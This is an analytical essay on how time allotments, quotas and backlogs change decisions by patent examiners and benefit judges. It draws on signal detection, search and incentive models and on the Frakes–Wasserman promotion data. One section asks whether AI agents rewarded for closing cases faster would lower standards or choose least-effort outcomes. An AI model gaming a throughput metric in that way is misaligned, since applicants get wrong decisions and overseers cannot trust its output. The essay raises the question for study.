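# How Pressure to Decide Faster Changes Decisions Made on Others' Behalf

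## What delegated judgment is and how its speed is managed

A patent examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office decides, on the government's behalf, whether an invention deserves a patent. The office allots her a fixed number of hours for each application, based on her seniority and the complexity of the technology. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example in *Intellectual Property* (2025) of an examiner who gets 16.6 hours for an application on a fishing lure and 27.7 for one on satellite communication. In that time she reads the application, searches older patents and technical literature for anything that already discloses the invention, writes a decision and answers the applicant's arguments. If the hours run out and she cannot state a reason to refuse, she must grant the patent. The U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; novelty* (2017) says "A person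 shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of the listed grounds applies, and Frakes and Wasserman (2014) point out in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that the office must prove such a ground.

Granting a patent is quicker than refusing one. To refuse an invention as obvious, for instance, the examiner starts with an older document that covers part of it and adds others until she can argue that a skilled person would have come up with the whole invention.

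Her job is an example of delegated judgment, in which an institution authorizes a person or a system to decide individual cases in its name, under rules that leave part of the answer to the decision-maker's reading of the evidence. Immigration judges who rule on asylum claims and judges who hear appeals over disability benefits do this work. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and similar officials, Lipsky (1980) observed that they train to respond to individuals but have to process people in bulk because of their caseloads. He argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to get through them, in effect become public policy. An agency that sets the pace of these decisions is therefore also making policy, even if it doesn't intend to.

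### Why institutions count cases

Checking whether the examiner decided the lure application correctly means searching the same literature again, which takes about as much work as the first search, and the checker may still disagree with her on a point where experts differ. Counting her finished applications takes almost no work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several duties, or several aspects of one duty, so a stronger reward for one draws attention away from the rest. Where volume is easy to measure and quality is not, payment by the piece may raise volume and lower quality. The harder quality is to measure, the weaker the reward for volume should be, and in some conditions the best contract is a flat wage.

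Agencies have mostly continued to measure output. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected patent examiners, who said that they put output ahead of the quality of their reviews; GAO had noted the same focus on output in 2016. Judicial independence gives some agencies a further reason to manage pace. The US Social Security Administration may not press its disability judges to decide a case, or a given percentage of cases, in a particular way, but it may monitor how quickly they work. According to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), it tracks how many days each case sits with a judge and gives every employee a tool for comparing their own output with the national average.

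Spottswood observes in *The Perils of Productivity* that people who want faster courts usually assume speed does little harm to other values. That assumption may be true in some places and false in others, and testing it requires specifying what could go wrong.

### Thresholds, evidence and defaults

The decision threshold is how strong the evidence must look before the decision-maker chooses one outcome over the other. A patent examiner who refuses a fishing lure because it broadly resembles an older one needs less evidence to refuse than a colleague who requires a near-exact match. Discriminability is how well the gathered evidence separates cases that qualify from cases that do not. An examiner who spends three hours on two lure applications may think both are equally new, but after fifteen hours has probably found the older patent that disqualifies one of them.

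A case gets the default outcome unless someone finds or proves a reason for the other result. The default is a grant for a patent application but a refusal for a disability claim, since a claimant who provides no medical evidence does not get benefits.

A wrong grant is the approval of a case that does not qualify, such as a patent on a lure that anglers have bought for decades. A wrong refusal is the denial of a case that does qualify, such as the claim of a worker whose back injury rules out work. A marginal case is one whose outcome changes when time, workload or incentives change, such as an application that an examiner grants when she has twelve hours but would refuse if she had twenty.

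Pressure to decide faster might lower the standard that a case has to meet, reduce the evidence gathered without changing the standard, or steer cases to whichever outcome takes the least work. In patent examination, the outcome that takes the least work is also the default. In disability hearings, the two can differ. Refusal is the default, but a judge may approve a claim without a hearing if the written record contains enough evidence, so approving a well-documented claim takes less work than refusing it.

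### Less time, a required number, a longer queue

The simplest way to hurry a decision-maker is to cut the time allotment, which is the number of hours an institution credits for deciding one case. The patent office does this when it promotes an examiner to a higher grade. Each application then gets less time on average, but the examiner can still use time saved on easy applications for hard ones.

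A quota sets a required number of completed cases per period, with consequences for falling short. In 2018, the US Justice Department set a quota of 700 cases a year for immigration judges. Dividing working hours by the quota gives the average time per case, but the quota also gives decision-makers a new reason to take cases that will close quickly and put off the others. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the law professors Daniel Ho and David Marcus put the load of a judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals at 25 to 30 cases a week. One of the judges told them, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." In a forty-hour week, that load leaves between 80 and 96 minutes for a case whose exhibits typically run to thousands of pages, though staff attorneys help write the decisions.

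Some quotas are less strict. The Social Security Administration has typically expected each disability judge to make 500 to 700 decisions a year when enough cases were waiting. In those periods, its managers also limited new assignments so that no judge decided too many cases. In fiscal 2023, the agency set no minimum and relied on benchmarks for how long a case should spend at each stage.

A growing queue can pressure decision-makers to work faster even without a rule requiring it. The US patent office had 576,103 unexamined applications in 2020 and 837,928 in January 2025, according to AGA (2026), an association of government accountants, and the wait for an examiner's first response lengthened from 14.8 to 20.5 months. A larger backlog doesn't itself reduce the time examiners have for each application, but they may hurry out of concern for the people waiting or because they expect managers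 to act. Managers may eventually shorten the time allotted or raise quotas. In the model in *Politics and Administration* (2016), a politician limits both an official's resources for checking eligibility and the number of people to be served, and the results include program errors and backlogs.

### What a changed grant rate can show

The outcome researchers can observe most easily is the grant rate, the share of decided cases that the decision-maker approves. A higher grant rate when time gets short does not necessarily mean that standards have slipped or errors have increased.

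Suppose an office decides 100 claims, of which 60 qualify. At first it is strict and grants 40 of the qualifying claims and none of the others, so it makes 20 wrong refusals. Then it relaxes and grants 55 of the qualifying claims and 5 of the others. The grant rate rises from 40 to 60 percent, and errors fall from 20 to 10. If the office then hurries and grants 45 of the qualifying claims and 15 of the others, errors triple to 30, but nobody watching only the grant rate will notice because it is still 60 percent.

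Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, points out that two judges who each favor plaintiffs half the time might agree on every case or on none, and that even if they always agree, they might always be wrong. Their rates do give a range for how often they disagree. If one judge grants a share *p* of a pool of cases and another would grant a share *q* of the same pool, they disagree on at least |*p* − *q*| of it and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

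That lower limit can be substantial. Hearing offices assign disability cases to judges by rotation, so judges in the same office should see broadly similar claims. Among judges with more than 200 closed cases in fiscal 2023, the SSA Office of the Inspector General found grant rates from 6 to 95 percent. In one office, one judge granted 91 percent of claims and another granted 21 percent. If their cases were similar, the two judges would have disagreed on at least 70 percent of them. If every case also had a single right answer, their average error rate was at least 35 percent.

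The Inspector General nevertheless concluded that a high or low rate does not in itself indicate error. For most of the 24 judges at the extremes, the agency's Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions, had agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed. Such agreement is compatible with such different rates only if the claims differed more than expected under rotation, the law leaves many cases open to either answer (Fischman's "indeterminacy"), or the council lets stand many decisions it would have made differently. The last is quite likely, because the council checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, and opposite decisions on the same file could both pass.

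To infer errors from patent grants, a study has to add an assumption. Frakes and Wasserman explicitly assume that examiners who have enough time reach the correct result on average. Under that assumption, the extra patents that examiners grant when they have less time are mistakes. Someone who believes that unhurried examiners reject too many applications would see the same patents as corrections.

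### Stand-ins for error

Researchers and agencies have no record of the correct decisions to check against, so they use substitutes. Appeals are the easiest to count, but they come almost entirely from people who lost, so a wrong grant rarely produces one. The number of appeals also depends on whether those people have the money and stamina to appeal, and a decision-maker can lower it by granting what people ask for. Prendergast (2003) modeled this last problem in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*. In the model, complaints are a primary means of overseeing officials, which gives officials a reason to grant what they should refuse.

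Reversals are an imperfect measure of error, though they look firmer because a higher body has examined the case. That body sees only appealed decisions, and it often returns one without finding the outcome wrong. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that the court that reviews the Board of Veterans' Appeals sent back about 80 percent of the appealed decisions over three years. About three quarters of the recorded reasons concerned an inadequate explanation, and the board reports that the court rarely reverses it outright. Board officials consider the adequacy of an explanation a subjective standard that gives the court wide latitude. This is only a partial defense, because many cases go back by agreement between the parties, which generally involves an admission that the department made a mistake or needs more information. Hurried judges can also be expected to explain their decisions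 poorly, so pressure could raise the share of decisions sent back even if the outcomes stayed as good.

A patent can be tested again later if a rival challenges it in court. GAO cites a study in which about 40 percent of litigated patents were found invalid. The patent office reported that 84 percent of patents met all four legal requirements in fiscal 2023. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because few patents reach court and those that do may be unusual. Invalidation is also hard to use in a study of speed because it comes years after the decision to grant the patent and misses applications that were wrongly refused.

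The remaining substitute is to have experts decide the cases again. If they review a random sample of grants and refusals, this avoids the problem that only some people appeal. Such a review is probably the best of these measures when the reviewers are independent and strict, but often they are not. Reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals look only for errors that the board calls "undebatable". The board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, but by the SIEPR article's count, the court overturned or returned three quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after reviewers had passed them as free of error. At the patent office, supervisors do not have to choose the work they review at random, and they may exclude errors they find from an examiner's rating.

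Even a good reviewer who reads only the file can't tell what evidence is missing. If the examiner never found the older patent, or the judge never asked for the hospital record, it won't be in the file, and the reviewer will agree with the decision. To detect missing evidence, the reviewer has to repeat the search.

### The question for AI agents

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. Institutions now hand some such decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry a task through several steps and act on the result. An AI agent that rules on refund requests or benefit claims is in much the same position as the patent examiner. It decides on behalf of an institution that can see how many cases it closed far more easily than how well it decided them. Suppose the agent scores better in training, gets higher ratings or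 earns its maker more when it closes cases faster. Does it then apply a lower standard to each case, look at less evidence, or choose whatever outcome takes the fewest steps?

Most of the evidence on people comes from institutions where the pace of work changed because of promotions that cut examiners' hours, quotas for judges, sudden jumps in caseload, or new targets and pay schemes, and from audits meant to catch the resulting harm. Evidence on AI agents comes from experiments and from companies that already pay for agents, or evaluate them, by the number of cases they resolve. The experiments have an advantage over studies of courts because a researcher can give an AI model the same file twice and change only the deadline, whereas nobody can watch a judge decide the same case afresh with more time and with less.

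## What theory predicts when decision-makers have less time

An examiner who grants more bad patents when she has less time to review them may have relaxed her standard, or she may have found less evidence against them. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a faint signal from background noise. Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors, which an institution could look for in its own decisions.

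### Less evidence or a lower threshold

Suppose the examiner finishes each file with a single score in mind for how patentable the invention looks. Inventions that qualify score higher on average than those that do not, but the scores in each group spread out along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability of her evidence, written d′. She grants every application that scores above her decision threshold, c. As in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, c counts from the midpoint between the averages, so a threshold of zero favors neither outcome and a negative one favors granting. Her chances of granting are then

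- Φ(d′/2 − c) for a case that qualifies, and
- Φ(−d′/2 − c) for a case that does not,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If half of all applications qualify, three examiners might compare as follows.

| Examiner | d′ | c | Qualifying cases granted | Other cases granted | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Hurried, with less evidence | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
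| Hurried, with a lower threshold | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 62% |

Both hurried examiners wrongly grant 31 percent of the cases that do not qualify, up from 16 percent, so an office that rechecks only its grants would have trouble telling the two examiners apart. The examiner with less evidence also wrongly refuses 31 percent of qualifying cases, about twice as many as before, while the examiner with the lower threshold wrongly refuses only 7 percent. An office can correct a low threshold by telling examiners to be stricter. If the problem is too little evidence, being stricter only replaces wrong grants with wrong refusals, and the office has to give examiners back the time they lost.

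The grant rate alone can't reliably show whether an examiner has less evidence or has become more lax, because a conscientious examiner with less evidence should also move her threshold. If 60 percent of applications qualify and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is ln(0.4/0.6)/d′, which falls from −0.20 to −0.41 when d′ falls from 2 to 1. The examiner has learned less from the file, so she relies more on knowing that most applications deserve a patent. Her grant rate rises from 62 to 68 percent, which an observer could easily mistake for laxity.

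### When the decision-maker has to find the evidence

A patent examiner must grant an application unless she finds a reason to refuse it, so a simple search model describes her work better than a pair of bell curves. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applications are invalid, and each invalid one has exactly one document that would defeat it, which the examiner finds at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance that she hasn't found it after t hours is e^(−0.1t).

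When the examiner's time per application falls from 20 hours to 10, the share of documents she misses rises from 13.5 to 36.8 percent, and the number of invalid patents she grants rises from 54 to 147. Her grant rate rises from 65.4 to 74.7 percent, although she applies the same standard throughout, refusing every application for which she finds the document.

Each further cut does more harm than the one before. Going from 20 hours to 15 adds about 35 wrong grants, and going from 10 to 5 adds about 95. If the examiner stops searching as soon as she finds the document, halving the limit saves about 6,900 hours over the 1,000 applications, and 6,000 of those hours come from valid applications, where there was nothing to find. A manager might therefore think the cut harmless, but nobody could have known in advance which hours would be fruitless.

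The direction of the error depends on the default outcome. Suppose a disability office refuses every claim unless the judge finds a medical record that proves it, 600 of 1,000 claims are valid, and judges find the proof at the same rate of 0.1 per hour. Cutting the time per claim from 20 hours to 10 raises wrong refusals from 81 to 221 and lowers the grant rate from 51.9 to 37.9 percent. The same loss of time therefore makes an office that grants by default look generous and one that refuses by default look harsh, even though neither has changed its standard for deciding cases.

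This can mislead anyone who applies the signal detection formulas to real decisions. Suppose the patent examiner also wrongly refuses 5 percent of valid applications for reasons unrelated to time. When her hours are halved, she only searches for less time, and every unfinished search ends in a grant. An analyst who converts her error rates into d′ and c would find that d′ fell from 2.7 to 2.0 and c moved from −0.27 to −0.65. The analyst would probably conclude that she had less evidence and, mistakenly, that she had also lowered her threshold for granting.

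A laboratory version of this task gave similar results. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then explored it through a small window they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag they had inspected. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5. If a participant ran out of time, the answer was recorded as "no target" by default.

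Accuracy was 90.4 percent in the slower group and 83.7 percent in the hurried one, and discriminability was 2.81 against 1.96. The hurried group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, and its false-alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. Hurried participants stopped searching sooner on bags without a weapon and inspected less of them. When a bag did contain one, they inspected about as much as the slower group, but faster, and overlooked more. So haste made the search both shorter and less careful, which in the search model would mean a rate below 0.1 as well as fewer hours.

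Time pressure also shifted the decision threshold toward "no target". Rieger and colleagues interpret this as hurried people demanding more evidence before they report a weapon. They may be right, but the same shift would appear if people answered "no target" by default when they ran out of time to finish searching, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers put 70 percent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. When participants had 10 seconds, the weapon's location didn't affect their accuracy, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points more accurate when it was in the usual place. People search the likely places first. If examiners do the same, for example by leaving foreign journals until last, then giving them less time will mostly harm decisions on unusual applications.

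Professionals who search for a living seem to respond in the same direction as novices using a mouse. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) cites research on technologists who screen slides for abnormal cells. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides on which they reported abnormal findings fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent.

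### Deciding when to stop

In the search model, the institution sets the hours, but decision-makers usually have some choice about when to stop. Sequential sampling models describe that choice. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) presents them as a natural extension of signal detection theory. The decision-maker keeps a running total of noisy evidence, and each new piece raises or lowers it a little. She chooses one outcome, such as a grant, if the total reaches an upper boundary, and the other if it reaches a lower boundary.

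In the simplest version, the running total of evidence starts midway between boundaries at +B and −B, and the evidence favors the correct answer by an average of v per unit of time. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of a correct decision is 1/(1 + e^(−2vB)) and the average decision time is (B/v)·tanh(vB). When v is 1, halving B from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average time by 70 percent and raises errors from 12 to 27 percent.

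A decision-maker who narrows her boundaries requires less evidence before she decides. This applies whether she ends up granting or refusing, so wrong grants and wrong refusals rise together. In signal detection terms, her discriminability has dropped but her decision threshold hasn't moved.

The prediction changes if she leans toward one outcome before she opens the file. In the model, her running total starts closer to that outcome's boundary. If it starts a quarter of a unit toward granting and the evidence is perfectly balanced, she grants 62.5 percent of cases with boundaries at ±1 and 75 percent with boundaries at ±0.5. With the same lean, this narrowing raises wrong grants from 21 to 54 percent among cases that do not qualify. Narrower boundaries give the lean more influence because she gathers less evidence to offset it before deciding.

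Speed instructions seem to narrow the boundaries. Trueblood and colleagues asked students and pathologists at Vanderbilt University to judge whether white blood cells in images were cancer cells. Participants had either five seconds and instructions to be accurate or one second and instructions to be quick. Under speed instructions, discriminability fell from 1.45 to 1.22 among the students and from 2.73 to 2.50 among the most experienced pathologists, though only the students' drop was statistically reliable. Neither group's threshold shifted reliably. The researchers fitted a sequential sampling model and found narrower boundaries under speed instructions but no lean toward either answer. A lean toward cancer appeared in both groups when a red dot before the image signaled a 65 percent chance of cancer.

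People can also respond to a time penalty that nobody has announced. Kira's team had four participants judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting, for points, and after many sessions secretly began to cancel some long trials, disguising the cancellations as ordinary technical interruptions. Participants sped up, by 34 percent on displays with no overall drift and by about 9 percent on the clearest ones, and became slightly less accurate. Kira and colleagues estimated that participants required less evidence the longer a trial lasted, and that this requirement fell more steeply once long trials risked cancellation. That is close to the best policy for earning points, because a case that is still unclear after a long look will probably stay unclear. It is less reassuring in an institution, where applicants with hard cases would get the most time but be judged on the lowest standard of evidence.

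How much accuracy people lose depends on how hard an experimenter pushes them. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) reports an experiment in which 20 people judged the tilt of a pattern under five levels of speed pressure, completing 5,000 trials each. Under the most extreme pressure, their performance was close to guessing, and their ability to tell the tilts apart rose roughly in line with response time. Rafiei and Rahnev also found that they could not reproduce the data by changing only the model's boundary, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding. Speed pressure altered every other part of the model as well.

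Researchers disagree about whether hurried people also learn less from each piece of evidence. In *Using mixture modeling to examine differences in perceptual decision-making*, speed instructions made local paid participants process information less efficiently, but *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports good evidence against this effect in children. The answer matters for setting time allotments because, if haste also lowers the examiner's rate of finding documents from 0.1 to 0.08 per hour, 10 hours of searching leaves 180 wrong grants instead of 147.

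A person's starting lean matters more when the decision involves a preference. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) gave 102 people 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, such as 95 for themselves and 18 for the stranger, or 85 and 21. When they had two seconds to choose, generous people became more generous and selfish people became more selfish. If time pressure only made choices noisier, everyone should have moved toward choosing each option half the time. Chen and Krajbich could reproduce the observed pattern in simulations only by giving each person a starting lean toward their usual choice.

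If judges behave like this, time pressure should widen the gap between lenient and strict judges, while the average grant rate might barely change. But pressure could also favor safety over habit. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, participants under more time pressure chose the safe option more often, whichever option they usually chose.

All these tasks take seconds, and in most of them the evidence is already on the screen. Their results support the general idea that people under pressure stop sooner, but an agency can't use them to estimate how many errors to expect from taking two hours off a twenty-hour search.

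### What a speed reward does to attention

In the theory so far, the decision-maker wants to be right but lacks time. Rewarding speed also changes her incentive to be right. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the employer pays a base wage plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured output. For example, an examiner can spend an hour closing cases, which the office counts, or checking them, which it can't measure. Assume that both tasks are equally tiring and that she will work a certain number of hours for the base wage alone.

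If the speed reward α is zero, the decision-maker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her hours as the office asks. If α is even slightly above zero, she earns more by closing cases but nothing extra by checking them, so she spends all her hours on closing. A flat wage is therefore better than any speed reward when decisions are worthless without checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. The bonus would draw effort away from care and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

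That all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the two tasks are perfect substitutes. In a more general version, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to its own value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra unit of effort on closing is worth 1 to the office and displaces half a unit of checking, and a full unit of checking is worth 3. The net value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the office would do better to discourage speed than to reward it. If closing cases quickly instead makes checking easier, perhaps because the examiner sees many similar inventions while her memory is fresh, a stronger speed reward is justified.

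Professionals may also care about unmeasured work for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (Ash and MacLeod, 2014) examines the 1,636 judges who sat on US state supreme courts between 1947 and 1994. Their salaries did not depend on output. When a state created a lower appeals court that took over some of their work, the judges used the time to write longer and better-researched opinions rather than work less, and later judges cited those opinions more often. Length and citations do not establish that the judges decided more cases correctly, but the finding makes it hard to believe that decision-makers drop all unmeasured effort as soon as something else is rewarded. It suggests a milder prediction, that decision-makers who take pride in their work will maintain its quality until they have too little time to do so.

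### The cheapest outcome that survives review

The multitask model implies that a patent examiner rewarded for speed will check applications less, but not that she will grant more of them. Whether she grants or refuses more depends on which outcome is more attractive to her. Granting may be more attractive because a refusal takes longer to write up.

Say she has finished searching and puts the chance that the invention qualifies at p. She would give up V hours of her time to decide this case correctly instead of wrongly, and refusing takes h hours longer than granting. Comparing the two options, she grants whenever

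p > 1/2 − h/(2V).

Consider a decision-maker who would give up V hours to make a correct decision instead of a wrong one, when refusing takes h hours longer than granting. If V is 20 and h is 4, she grants whenever the probability that granting is correct, p, is above 0.40. Time pressure makes each hour more valuable, so she will give up fewer hours for a correct decision. If V falls to 10, she grants whenever p is above 0.30. When granting and refusing take equal work, h is zero and her threshold stays at 0.50 however scarce time becomes. When refusing is quicker, h is negative and pressure makes her stricter.

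This effect is stronger when an examiner has less evidence. After searching for twenty hours, she is usually fairly sure, and a four-hour difference in writing time rarely changes her decision. After five hours, she is unsure about many more applications, and that difference could change her decision on any of them.

Review limits how much effort a decision-maker can save by deciding quickly, because a decision that is sent back takes more work. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a trial judge who favors neither party but dislikes being reversed. The losing party decides how hard to work on an appeal, and a party with more resources is more likely to find an error. If the judge dislikes a reversal more than she values a correct outcome, she tilts close cases toward the party that would mount the stronger appeal. In one illustration, she dislikes a reversal six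 times as much as she values a correct outcome, and the defendant can appeal more easily than the plaintiff. Solving the model with those values shows that she rules for the plaintiff only when she is at least about 56 percent sure the plaintiff is right. This tilt is modest and doesn't affect clear cases. If she minds reversal less, she tilts toward the weaker party, because she can rely on the stronger party to find her mistakes if it loses. Either way, she puts no more effort into a case than an impartial rule would call for, and she puts less into close cases.

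Hübert did not model time pressure, and in the model effort is equally burdensome to the judge whichever party wins. But the fear of reversal and the burden of writing could easily work together. If they do, one conjecture is that pressure to decide faster moves marginal cases toward the outcome that requires the least remaining work, among those likely to survive review. That work includes gathering any evidence still needed, writing the decision, and the expected work of dealing with an appeal or a returned file.

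For patents, the default, the amount of writing and the risk of an appeal all favor granting. A rise in patents when examiners have less time would therefore fit the conjecture and the plain search model equally well. Disability claims offer a better test because these forces can favor different decisions. The default is refusal, so a judge who runs out of time on a file with little evidence should refuse. But approving a well-documented claim is quicker than refusing it and brings no appeal, so the same judge should approve more of these claims when rushed. The conjecture thus predicts that time pressure will make the same judge more likely to approve some claims and less likely to approve others.

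The conjecture can be tested only if researchers establish which outcome takes the least work before they see which one increased. They can do this from time records or from the rules on what each decision must contain. A shift toward the outcome that takes more work and is no safer on review would most clearly refute the conjecture. It would also fail if an agency started to require written reasons for grants as well as refusals, and hurried decision-makers went on favoring grants as much as before.

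Other results would favor rival explanations. If wrong grants and wrong refusals rose by similar amounts wherever decision-makers had less time, thin evidence would be enough to explain the errors, regardless of how much work each outcome takes. If lenient judges became more lenient while strict judges in the same office became stricter, their existing leanings would matter more than the work involved, because they all face roughly the same paperwork.

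## Patent examiners whose time per application was cut

When the US patent office promotes an examiner, it gives her less time for each application. She keeps doing the same job, usually in the same field of technology, and her applications don't get easier. Researchers have used this to compare each examiner's decisions before and after the cut, across thousands of examiners.

### Counts, hours and grades

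The USPTO measures examiners' output in "counts", and every application is worth two, according to its slide presentation *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). An examiner earns the largest share for her first action, the letter accepting or rejecting the applicant's claims, because most of the work comes at that stage. She earns the rest for a final rejection and when the case ends. The office converts her counts into hours and compares them with the hours she spent examining. If she earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining, she has produced 105 percent of her expected output.

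The patent office sets the hours an examiner gets for an application by taking the standard for the application's technology at GS-12, a middle grade on the federal pay scale, and dividing it by a factor that rises from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.35 at GS-14. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields that Frakes and Wasserman studied, the standard was 31.6 hours, so an examiner got 45.1 hours at GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, an examiner got 19.7 hours at GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. The office had hardly changed these allotments since 1976, apart from adding two hours to every application in 2010.

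The legal default already favors granting, and the count system gives examiners another reason to grant. After a "final" rejection, the applicant can appeal, or amend the claims and ask the examiner to continue, so only a grant lets the examiner close the file by her own decision. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) described a system in which examiners earned counts for first actions and closed cases but nothing for a final rejection. Examiners now get some credit for a final rejection, though the file may still come back.

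### Grant rates before and after promotion

In a study circulated in 2014 and published in 2017, Frakes and Wasserman matched 1.4 million patent applications to the grades of about 9,000 examiners. The applications had been filed since March 2001 and closed by July 2012. Their statistical model includes a separate baseline for each examiner, called a fixed effect, so examiners who have always granted freely don't distort the comparison. It also accounts for changes across the whole office from year to year.

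The comparison would still mislead if promoted examiners received better applications. Most supervisors who spoke to Lemley and Sampat assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and a minority gave the oldest one waiting to whoever had just finished a case. Neither rule depends on how good the invention looks. Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether the size of the applicant, which an examiner can't influence, varied with the examiner's grade. The share of large applicants rose by 4.5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-12 and then stayed level, so the assumption that assignment is unrelated to grade is most doubtful at the lowest grades.

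The table gives the hours for artificial intelligence and, for all technologies together, the change in an examiner's results since GS-7, in percentage points.

| Grade | Hours per application | Grant rate | Grant rate, allowing for years of experience | Patents renewed at four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
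| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 | −8.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 | −15.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 | −21.7 |

When examiners had about half the hours per application that they had at GS-7, their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher. The office's average grant rate was 68 percent. Stricter comparisons reduce the difference to 10.8 points (allowing for years of experience) and 9.3 points (following only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14). Using the 19-point estimate, Frakes and Wasserman calculated that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had the same hours as a GS-7 examiner.

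### Experience, pay and supervision

An examiner who rises in rank also gains experience, which might itself change her decisions. Lemley and Sampat studied nearly 10,000 applications from January 2001. Examiners with eight or more years at the office granted patents 11 percentage points more often than newcomers, and the patents they granted were 13 points more likely to have had no rejections along the way. They also cited about 1.7 fewer earlier patents per case than newcomers, who cited roughly 6.5. Lemley and Sampat suggested that veterans might be out of touch with their field, free from review, or short of time because of their higher quotas. They had only one month of applications and no record of examiners' grades, so they couldn't determine which explanation was right.

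Another possibility was that the strictest examiners tended to quit. Lemley and Sampat found little sign of this, since examiners who left within five years granted patents about as often as those who stayed.

Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise in grant rates with experience when they compared different examiners, but not when they followed the same examiners over time. At a given grade, an examiner's grant rate climbed by about 8 percentage points in her first few years, leveled off, and by her fourteenth year was back where it started. At GS-14, where many examiners stay for years, the rate jumped on arrival and had dropped about 7 points by the ninth year. Examiners kept gaining experience and getting regular pay raises as the rate fell, so neither can explain the jump.

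This reply is weaker for the lowest grades. Promotions below GS-12 usually come within a year, so an examiner's first promotions coincide with the years in which experience seems to raise her grant rate most. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that they can separate the effects of promotion and experience in these grades only by looking at examiners who were promoted more slowly.

A more serious problem is that some promotions also reduce supervision. When an examiner gains partial signing authority at GS-13, she can send out first actions without a senior colleague's approval, and at GS-14 she can sign everything. Without that review, she might be less careful even if she had plenty of time. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in review. They also consider changes in informal review an unlikely explanation, because supervisors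 would have to relax it abruptly at each promotion and then slowly tighten it again.

That answers only part of the objection. Promotion from GS-7 to GS-13 cuts the time for an artificial intelligence application by 17.6 hours and, after adjusting for experience, raises the grant rate by 5.0 percentage points. The next two promotions, which also loosen supervision, cut only 4.1 hours but raise the rate by 5.8 points, about five times as much per hour lost. Without adjusting for experience, they raise it nearly twice as much per hour lost as the earlier promotions do. Under the search model, later cuts should also do more harm, so the pattern doesn't prove that supervision matters. But a cautious reader would rely only on the earlier promotions, in which examiners lost 39 percent of their time and their grant rate rose by 5.0 to 13.5 points.

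### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

Frakes and Wasserman had no direct measure of validity, so they looked at what later happened to the patents. Owners pay fees to keep a patent in force and tend to let a worthless one lapse. Patents that examiners issued at GS-14 were 22 points less likely to be renewed after four years than those they had issued at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight. Citations by later patents, another common measure of value, rose by about 5 percent between GS-7 and GS-11 and then fell back to roughly where they started. They reasoned that if an examiner's average patent gets worse as the examiner grants more, the extra patents must be below average.

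The extra patents can't explain the whole fall in renewals. The estimates imply a grant rate of about 54 percent at GS-7 and 73 percent at GS-14, so the extra patents make up about 26 percent of those granted at the higher grade. If owners had abandoned every one of them, the renewal rate would have dropped by at most 26 points, well short of the 42-point fall. Either the rest of the examiner's patents also got worse, or something other than the extra grants lowered renewals. Renewal also measures commercial value. An owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed, or keep paying for an invalid one because it keeps competitors away.

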